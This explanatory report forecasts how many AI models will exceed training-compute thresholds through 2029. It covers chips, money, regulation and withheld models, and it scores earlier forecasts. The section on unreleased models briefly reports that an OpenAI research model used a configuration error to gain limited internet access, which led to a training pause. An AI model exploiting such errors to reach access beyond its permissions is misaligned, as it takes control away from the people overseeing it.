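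When the largest training runs grow again depends on how many chips companies can spare. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, and the company also needed chips for experiments and customers. He did not expect a new run of that size until 2027, whereas Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply that the largest model of 2026 will use 1.5×10^27 FLOP. If that model is no bigger than Grok 4, the formula gives 10 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 instead of 17.

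OpenAI has since published some indirect evidence that base training is advancing again. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that solved open mathematical problems. Progress accelerated steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute.

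These measurements can't be converted into FLOP, because better training methods lower perplexity too. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If so, the largest training runs may have grown much less than model capabilities.

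Experiments use much of the compute that forecasters might assign to training. Epoch AI's uncertain estimates put OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes both experiments and final training runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* used new evidence from the stock-market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and also found that final runs were a minority of research spending.

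Epoch AI found from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. If final training runs were still a minority of the research half, they used less than a quarter of the total, well below the 40% that Kumar and Manning assumed. Only a further fall would affect their forecast. If the training fraction halved in 2026 and stayed at that level, there would be 4.4 fewer models above 10^26 FLOP each year, reducing the three-year total from 83 to about 70.

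Demand from users could cause such a fall. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens users request is growing about tenfold. It calculates that Nvidia's newest chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model (one that anyone can download), could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones. Its estimates of demand range from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so a shortage would appear first in long coding sessions. For short requests, the highest demand estimate would overtake capacity in about a year and a half if both growth rates held.

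Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models generating the tokens are. A shortage would give developers a reason to move chips from training to serving paying customers, and to offer smaller models. It would also raise prices, which would help developers pay for more chips.

The projections also depend on how training compute is counted. A developer can use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Including it could push many small models over a threshold without any change in how developers train them.

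### Concentration and new entrants

The concentration of AI compute mainly affects the largest-model share in Kumar and Manning's method and the number of models near the frontier in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

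The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for those five, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column shows the calculated time each developer would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP if it used every chip at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Days for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
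| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.9 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4.8 |

No developer would use its chips this way, since they are spread over many sites and mostly busy with other work. But a shortage of chips can't explain why only three models are known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, because by these figures any of the five developers could train several such models a year with a small part of its fleet. Either they chose to use the compute differently or they trained models whose size they haven't disclosed.

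The leading companies' share of the world's compute is growing. OpenAI's compute has increased about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if those rates continued, two companies that together started with 20% of the world's compute would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, updated in November 2026, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

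If the largest run grew fourfold a year and total training compute only threefold, the largest model's share of that compute would rise from 0.158 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2028. The annual count of models above 10^26 FLOP would level off at about 15 instead of climbing to 37, and the three-year total would be about 45 instead of 83, unless the leading developers used their extra compute to train more models rather than larger ones.

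New entrants would raise the count, and a fixed compute threshold gets easier for them to reach every year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. That is roughly 0.2% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025, and the chips and their servers would cost around $1 billion. Dozens of companies and governments could afford that if they saw a reason to.

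Chinese developers collectively have enough chips to train frontier models. An April 2026 report listed by Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Money is a tighter constraint, because China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI.

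Open-weight developers have stayed close to the frontier in capability, but they may add few models to a count based on compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts them four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. In May 2026, the most capable open-weight model on the Epoch Capabilities Index was Kimi K2.6, at about the level of GPT-5. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token, according to Epoch AI. Its developer would therefore have needed about 52 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two main regulatory thresholds. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on fewer than 16 trillion tokens, so Kimi K2.6 may well be below that threshold.

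It is harder to tell when a developer has stopped training frontier models than when one has started. xAI trained two of the three models known to exceed 10^26 FLOP, but in 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates the price at up to $15 billion a year, including part of Colossus 2. xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it would have been premature to remove the company from a list of active developers because of the rental.

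### Chips, power and money

Shortages would slow the growth of total training compute and of the largest training run. The companies' plans for 2026 and 2027 show little sign of this. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of the year, its power use will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year from 1.9 GW in 2025, and its computing power will have grown faster because newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

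Chip supply is tight but growing fast. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 and that its customers still wanted more. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPU chips Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s. That quarter's shipments had more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

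Two Epoch AI articles from late 2025 disagree somewhat about how smoothly data centre construction can continue. One argues that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think, while the other expects that longer lead times will slow the growth of training compute. Both could be right, since a company may be able to get power for every site it plans and still wait longer for each larger one.

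Investors have so far been willing to finance AI compute. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, comprising $34.5 billion for Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five data-centre projects. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

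The debt is less reassuring than its size suggests. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it, and Google supports the data-centre leases. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which is also repaid last. If demand for AI fell, the suppliers would have to honour their guarantees while their income was falling.

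The constraint becomes more serious towards the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. The leading developers can grow faster than this spending only while their share of the world's compute is rising. After that, fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

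Without such growth, spending that rises by 70% a year buys two to three times as much computing capacity each year. A forecaster could reasonably assume that the largest training run grows 4 times a year up to 2027 and 2 to 3 times a year afterwards. If growth slows to 2 times a year only in 2028, the count above 10^26 FLOP that year falls from 37 to 32. Supply limits therefore matter little for a forecast to 2028 and considerably more for one to 2030. They barely affect counts above 10^25 FLOP, because runs of that size use a tiny part of the available chips.

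### Models that developers train but don't release

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the second half of 2026. In August, it stopped reinforcement learning intended for deployed models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The pause began on 20 September (unwire.hk, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出*, 2026), and training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

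The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total. Delays of that length change an annual count only if they push a release into the next year.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use, and six days later it began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. A count of 2026 products thus lost one name and gained two within weeks, but a count of base training runs may not have fallen, since GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 could share one.

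Longer-lasting restrictions would have a larger effect. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and discussions about keeping future models for internal use or not training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed that the company had delayed the base training of a recent model to improve security, and an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither company has announced a general halt.

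Much of this account rests on anonymous sources, but there is public evidence that strong unreleased models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking tools Lean and Mathlib said they had verified the proof.

Whether a count includes models that developers withhold depends on its rules. Kumar and Manning forecast released models, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't count. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP doesn't require a release, so a withheld model could qualify once its developer had described it. California's definition of a frontier model depends on training compute, not release. Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case because Anthropic gave only some customers access. A count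 limited to publicly available models would leave it out.

Including withheld models raises the count of models above a fixed compute threshold but may lower the count of models near the frontier. For example, including Claude Mythos, informally estimated at about 10^27 FLOP, adds one model to the count above 10^26 FLOP. But it also doubles the compute a later model needs to count as near the frontier, so those just above the old cutoff are no longer counted.

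No public data show what fraction of their large models developers are keeping internal. As a rough illustration, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic would normally account for half of the 28 new models above 10^26 FLOP that the formula gives for 2027. If they kept half of theirs internal, developers would release 21 in total. The forecast would then overstate releases but not the number of large models in existence. A decision to stop training would lower both numbers.

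### Regulation

Regulators can change the number of models above a legal threshold much faster than developers can, by moving the threshold. If the European Commission had raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, the number of known models above it would have fallen from 33 to 2. The evidence so far is mixed on how likely such changes are. As of July 2026, the Commission had kept its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the United States announced the withdrawal of its AI Diffusion Framework four months after issuing it.

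The idea that developers will hold a model just below a threshold is more speculative. They have a motive, because a model above the threshold brings extra duties, and the new training techniques have made it easier to get good performance from a smaller run. But training a smaller model also saves money, so the size of Kimi K2.6, for example, is no evidence that its developer was avoiding European law.

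The formula puts a limit on the effect. With a largest-model share of 0.158, the number of models between a threshold and twice that threshold is:

ln(2) ÷ 0.158 ≈ 4.4 a year

If every developer planning a run in that range cut it to stay below the threshold, the annual count would fall by about 4. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2026, that would be 4 of 34 models. The drop could be larger if developers cut their runs by more than half.

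Outsiders would struggle to detect avoidance on this scale. It should produce an unusual cluster of models just below the threshold, but errors in the compute estimates would scatter those models on both sides of it. Only disclosures from developers could show the avoidance clearly.

A developer can also keep a model out of the EU market. This lowers the number of models that the AI Act covers, which affects forecasts of regulators' workloads, but it doesn't change worldwide counts.

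Voluntary limits could have a stronger effect than current laws. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can monitor their models better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree to limit how capable their systems become and to add new safeguards before each increase in capability. These were still proposals at the end of November 2026.

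A limit on perplexity would restrict capability, not compute, and the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall over time. Suppose a model at the limit takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, which is within the range of published estimates. The same performance would take 1.7×10^26 FLOP after one year and 5.6×10^25 after two. No developer would then need more than 10^26 FLOP to reach the limit, and the annual count of models above that threshold could fall towards zero. Developers might still train small models for longer than necessary, because small models are cheaper to run. This is conjecture, but none of the published forecasts allows for a count that falls to zero.

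### AI-assisted research and release intervals

If AI systems do part of the work of building new models, each developer may release models more often. In Epoch AI's method, that would raise the total number of notable models.

OpenAI claims that this has begun, though on a modest scale. According to The Free Press Journal's account of Pachocki's post, AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models, and he thinks AI-driven research could bring a great many fundamental advances in base training as soon as 2027. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. That rate can't continue for long, because use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Greater use also may not mean that the researchers finish models correspondingly faster.

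The strongest evidence against crediting automation for all of the recent speedup is that OpenAI attributes only part of its steep progress in 2026 to it. Release intervals are also inconclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly doubled their release pace in 2025, but Z.ai released models less often as 2026 went on, even though coding agents were available to everyone.

Several steps in building a model depend on hardware more than on researchers' time. The longest training runs for base models take months, and their length depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't scale up GPT-5's further training because it lacked good training data and didn't have enough compute or time for experiments. AI can help design experiments and produce data, but each experiment still needs chips. Faster research might worsen the chip shortage by giving developers more ideas to test.

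The effect on the count depends on how developers use the time they save. If they released twice as many models of every size, Epoch AI's count would double. If they made room for extra models by halving the largest-model share, each year's largest model would be half as big, and the total above 10^26 FLOP for 2026 to 2028 would rise from 83 to about 140 under Kumar and Manning's method. If they used better methods to get the same performance from smaller runs, the number of releases could rise while the count above 10^26 FLOP fell.

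## Scoring past forecasts and updating them to 2029

Kumar and Manning's forecast and Epoch AI's are now about a year and a half old. The end of 2025, their first target date, has passed, and the end of 2026 is a few weeks away. That is long enough for a first score, although some results are still undecided because compute figures for recent models are missing.

### How to score a count forecast

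Before looking at the outcome, a scorer should settle the compute threshold, whether a model must be released to count, and whether versions built on one base training run count separately. The scorer should also name the dataset and, because definitions change, the date of the copy used. For example, Epoch AI applied the label "frontier model" to the top five models by training compute in April 2025, but to the top ten in July 2026. A forecast of frontier models made in April 2025 would therefore have looked too low in July 2026, even if developers had released exactly what the forecaster expected.

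Compute estimates can arrive months after a model's release, so it makes sense to publish a provisional score at the target date and a final one 12 to 18 months later. Anyone testing a method on past years also needs copies of the data from those years. A forecaster in 2022 didn't know about the models that Epoch AI added in 2024, and a test that includes them makes the method look more accurate than it is.

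The simplest score records whether the outcome fell inside the forecaster's interval. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. But a forecaster can pass any single test by giving a very wide interval. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, recommends fixing the test in advance and using either this kind of coverage or a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe. A common rule for 90% intervals is the interval score, where lower is better:

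score = (upper end − lower end) + 20 × distance of the outcome from the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2025 was 32 to 64. If the outcome is 33, they score 32, the width of the interval. If it is 25, which is 7 below the interval, they score 32 + 20 × 7, or 172. A more cautious forecaster who had said 20 to 90 would score 70 in both cases, which is worse than their score in the first case and better in the second.

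Counts of 33 and 25 are both defensible from the same public data. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 32 released models, and adding Grok 4 makes 33. Leaving out the eight models with no numerical estimate gives 25.

### The published backtests

Kumar and Manning compared their method's results with 24 observed counts, one for each of three fixed and three frontier-relative thresholds in each year from 2020 to 2023. All 24 counts were within the method's 90% intervals.

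This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Kumar and Manning chose the method's settings using data from 2017 to 2023, so the test years had already shaped the forecasts. Four of the 24 counts are zero because no model had yet reached the threshold, and any method with a roughly correct estimate of the largest model's training compute would get those right. The remaining counts overlap heavily, because a model above 10^24 FLOP is also above 10^23, and a model released in 2021 is still in the cumulative count for 2023.

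If the 24 tests were independent and the intervals were accurate, the chance of no misses would be only 8% (0.9^24), so the lack of misses would suggest the intervals were too wide. If the overlap leaves only about four independent tests, one for each year, the chance is 66%, and the lack of misses is almost no evidence about the intervals' accuracy. The backtest shows that the method can reproduce the recent past, as expected of a method with adjustable settings.

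Epoch AI tested its method by fitting trends to data up to 2022 and up to 2019, then using each trend to forecast the number of new models in 2024. It compared these forecasts with the actual counts at the top four compute thresholds. The average error was 5 models for the two-year forecast and 8.5 for the five-year one.

Epoch AI's later list has 17 models above 10^25 FLOP for 2024, of which 14 have a numerical estimate. Relative to those totals, an error of 5 models is about a third and an error of 8.5 is at least half. But even a forecaster who knew the underlying rate exactly would be off by about 3.6 models on average, if the expected count were 20 and releases were independent. A two-year error of 5 is therefore respectable, particularly as the first models above 10^25 FLOP appeared only in 2023, after the data ended.

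The test has several weaknesses. Epoch AI extrapolated the average trend in training compute instead of calculating it from investment, hardware and the spread of models, so the test provides little evidence about the parts of the full method that cause the most disagreement. Both forecasts were for 2024, an unusual year in which the largest known training run didn't grow. The 2024 data were still incomplete in May 2025, so some forecasts that looked too high may since have proved accurate. Epoch AI also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the number of new models stays the same.

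Whether an older Epoch AI forecast looks too high or too low depends on the date it is checked. Epoch AI expected the top models to pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 was the first model known to do so, in February 2025. It missed the forecast date by less than two months, but its training compute was almost twice what the trend implied for its release date. The same trend, starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, reaches 2.3×10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knew of by then was still Grok 4, at less than a quarter of that, so the forecast now looks much too high.

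### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the models needed to score the newer forecasts have no compute estimate. Costa collected public data on 62 important models up to 12 August 2026. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but only 8 of the 27 closed ones did, and none of the closed models released in 2026 did. The sample is incomplete, but it covers the models most likely to matter at high thresholds. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the year. Scaling up the known models in proportion would therefore give a misleading total.

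Two counts can bracket the answer. The strict count includes only released models that Epoch AI has listed or estimated above the threshold. The generous count adds models that could plausibly qualify:

- Above 10^25 FLOP, it assumes that developers kept up the pace of early 2025, 2.4 models a month, from the 32 released models on Epoch AI's list at the end of May.
- Above 10^26 FLOP, it adds four 2025 models from leading developers to the three known ones: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 is missing because it very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5.
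- For 2026, it adds 17 more models above 10^26 FLOP. SwiftAlerts' yearly pace of major releases supplies 15 of these (6 from Anthropic, 5 from OpenAI and 4 from Google), and Meta and xAI supply one each.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Strict count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, end of 2025: Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 33 | 49 |
| Above 10^25, end of 2026: Kumar and Manning | 77 (51–119) | 33 | 78 |
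| Above 10^26, end of 2025: Kumar and Manning | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2025: Epoch AI, median scenario | about 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2025: Epoch AI staff, average 90th percentile | 25 | 3 | 7 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2026: Kumar and Manning | 24 | 3 | 24 |
| Above 10^26, end of 2026: Epoch AI, median scenario | about 30 | 3 | 24 |

Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP has done well so far. The 2025 outcome is inside their interval under both counts, and the generous count is close to their median in both years. The strict count for 2026 is well below the interval, but it has barely changed since mid-2025 because Epoch AI's list stops there. However, if all 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out were above the threshold, the generous count for 2025 would be 71, just above the interval.

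The forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP look too high. Kumar and Manning's medians match the generous count, but only because that count treats every major release as a separate model above the threshold. Many of those releases probably share a base training run. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro among the models that set capability records in the first half of 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many base training runs produced these three models. Epoch AI's median forecast is higher than even the generous count in both years. Its conservative scenario, about 10 models by the end of 2026, lies between the strict and generous counts and may turn out to be closest to the true number.

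The strict count is surely too low as well. It would mean that no developer had released a model above 10^26 FLOP since July 2025, although each of the five largest had enough chips to train one in a few days.

In the July 2024 staff survey, when no released model was known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's staff gave 90th-percentile forecasts for 2026 that averaged 25 models. Each person thought there was a one-in-ten chance of exceeding their own figure. The outcome at the start of 2026 was far below 25 under either count. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because nine in ten outcomes should fall below a 90th-percentile forecast, and this one would also have fallen below a forecast of 1,000. The survey matters more for its effect on Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, which was fitted to the figure of 25 and so started 2026 with at least three times as many models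 as the generous count.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms publish questions, collect probabilities from many people and later declare the answers. Their questions on training compute have mostly been about the size or cost of the largest training run, not the number of models. Several of these questions have ended without a useful score.

One example is Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline of the end of 2025. The 32 forecasters gave it a 90% chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because it depended on a government process that ended that day, when President Trump revoked the executive order requiring developers to report such runs. Grok-3 passed the threshold four weeks later, so the forecasters were right about the technology but received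 no credit.

Another question on the same site concerns the compute gap between the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries on 1 January 2030. The median of its 24 forecasts was 2.6×10^25 FLOP, and the highest was 2.7×10^26. By July 2025, Grok 4's compute already exceeded that of GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's list, by about 4.6×10^26 FLOP. The forecast looks badly out of date, although the gap could still shrink before 2030. Forecasters have little reason to revise their answers to small questions with distant deadlines.

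At least one forecast of training cost can be scored cleanly. In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the median forecast for the first year was $128 million, with half the probability between $60 million and $214 million. Metaculus resolved that year at $178 million, inside the range. A well-calibrated 50% range should contain the outcome only half the time, so one success is weak evidence of skill.

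A question can also resolve unambiguously because of something forecasters didn't have in mind. *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett, 2020) drew 203 forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it as yes in March 2022. The site also listed a version limited to "dense" models, which use all of their parameters on every input. Because of that restriction, forecasters gave it a 15% chance, compared with 90% for the original.

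Late resolution is another problem. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) stopped taking forecasts in March 2025 and was still unresolved in July. Its unit is also easy to get wrong. One petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP, so Grok 4's training took about 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the best-worded question of the group, is still open. It is about a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Developers' own statements take precedence, followed by Epoch AI's estimates at any level of confidence. If a later estimate shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold, the administrators void the question. If a model comes out without a compute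 figure, they wait for one and then resolve the question as of the model's publication date. The rules set no limit on this wait, and the closed models of 2026 have no public estimates, so the question could stay unresolved long after its deadline.

### A worked update to the end of 2029

The following forecast of released models above 10^26 FLOP is an illustration. Its steps matter more than its result, and readers who disagree with an input can substitute their own.

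The starting point is the count at the end of 2026, which is between 3 and 24. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(3 × 24), or about 8.5.

Each of the three forecasting methods then gives the number of new models for 2027 to 2029.

**Extending past counts.** The count of models above 10^26 FLOP began in 2025, so 2027 is its third year. Among notable models with compute estimates, the 10^23 FLOP threshold has the longest record. Counting from 2020, 20 new models exceeded it in the third year and 25 in the fourth. If that number grew by another 25%, it would reach 31 in the fifth. Third-year counts for other thresholds range from 11 above 10^24 FLOP to about 29 above 10^25 FLOP, where the 29 assumes that the pace of early 2025 continued all year.

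**Dividing total compute.** This method again uses the formula ln(M ÷ t) ÷ s, with a threshold t of 10^26 FLOP and a largest-model share s of 0.2. Informal estimates put M, the compute of the largest model, at around 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If M grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for the computing power of newly sold AI chips, the count for 2027 is:

ln(2.5×10^27 ÷ 10^26) ÷ 0.2 = ln(25) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 16 models

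The same calculation gives 21 for 2028 and 25 for 2029.

Epoch AI's median inputs put the largest run at about 10^27 FLOP in mid-2025. If the informal estimates are right, the largest run reached that size about a year later. A simple correction is to delay the whole forecast by one year, so that its increments for 2026 to 2028, about 20, 50 and 57, apply to 2027 to 2029.

| Method | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | New models | Total from a start of 9 |
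|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending past counts | 20 | 25 | 31 | 76 | 85 |
| Dividing total compute | 16 | 21 | 25 | 62 | 71 |
| Starting from the largest run | 20 | 50 | 57 | 127 | 136 |

The methods nearly agree on 2027 and then separate, mostly because Epoch AI expects many more models well below the frontier. With equal weights, the middle of the three totals on a logarithmic scale is:

(85 × 71 × 136)^(1/3) ≈ 94 models

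The starting count for 2026 is unknown, but changing it from 9 to 3 or 24 moves each total by at most 15, so it matters less than the choice of method. The largest-model share matters more than the starting count, since a share of 0.1 would double the 62 new models in the total-compute method and a share of 0.4 would halve them.

The result also needs a range. Across the three methods and both extreme starts, the totals run from 65 to 151. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for 2028 extends by a factor of about 1.8 on either side of its median. A factor of 2 seems reasonable for the trend here, since this forecast covers another year and has to allow for developers slowing down or withholding models. Disagreement over which releases count as separate models adds a further factor, perhaps 1.5 either way. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

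√(ln(2)² + ln(1.5)²) ≈ 0.80, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.2

That gives a rough 90% range of 42 to 210 models. Epoch AI's original median of 235 is just above that range. Kumar and Manning's original assumptions give about 125, which is well inside it.

This is a range for the models that will exist, but a public dataset will show only those with a compute estimate. In Costa's sample, 8 of the 27 closed models had one, or about 30%. The share for future models could plausibly be anywhere from 10%, if the silence of 2026 continues, to 90%, if new laws or a change of policy bring disclosure back. Multiplying 94 by 0.3 gives about 28 models. The extra uncertainty is a factor of 3 either way, which raises the combined factor to about 3.9:

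√(ln(2)² + ln(1.5)² + ln(3)²) ≈ 1.36

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2029 | Median | Rough 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 94 | 42–210 |
| Released and listed with a compute estimate | 28 | 7–110 |

Uncertainty about disclosure widens the second range more than uncertainty about the trend and the definition combined. A forecaster who knew exactly how many models developers would train and release would still have a ninefold range for the number in the dataset. The reliability of both ranges depends on the factors of 2, 1.5 and 3, which are judgements.

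### Wording the question

A forecast can only be scored if its wording is precise. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. At the pace of early 2025, developers would have released 20 such models by late December. Whether that makes the forecast right depends on what "tens" and "coming months" mean, and on compute figures that nobody has published.

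A version of the 2029 forecast that someone could resolve might read: "In the copy of Epoch AI's AI Models dataset downloaded on 1 July 2031, how many models published by 31 December 2029 have training compute above 10^26 FLOP?" It would need a few rules:

- A developer's statement about its own model overrides Epoch AI's estimate.
- Epoch AI's central estimate counts at any confidence grade. A model with no numerical estimate doesn't count, even if Epoch AI thinks it is above the threshold.
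- Customers outside the developer must have had access by the end of 2029. Limited access is enough.
- Models count once if the dataset or the developer says that they share a base training run. Otherwise they count separately.
- If Epoch AI has stopped updating the dataset, the last copy from 2031 applies. If there is none, the question is void.

The 18-month wait leaves time for late estimates, and the fixed download date prevents the open-ended delay that the RAND Forecasting Initiative's rules allow. Using a count also means the question need not be voided when an old model gets a new estimate, which adds one to the total. Counting speculative entries will sometimes make the total wrong, but a fixed rule lets two people with the same file reach the same answer.

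These rules make it possible to test the forecast in the table's second row, which has a median of 28. Only disclosures from developers could settle the forecast in the first row. The forecaster should revise both each year by replacing projected increments with observed ones. Compute estimates for the closed models of 2026 would be the most useful new information, because they would narrow the range for the starting count and show how long the public has to wait for such figures.
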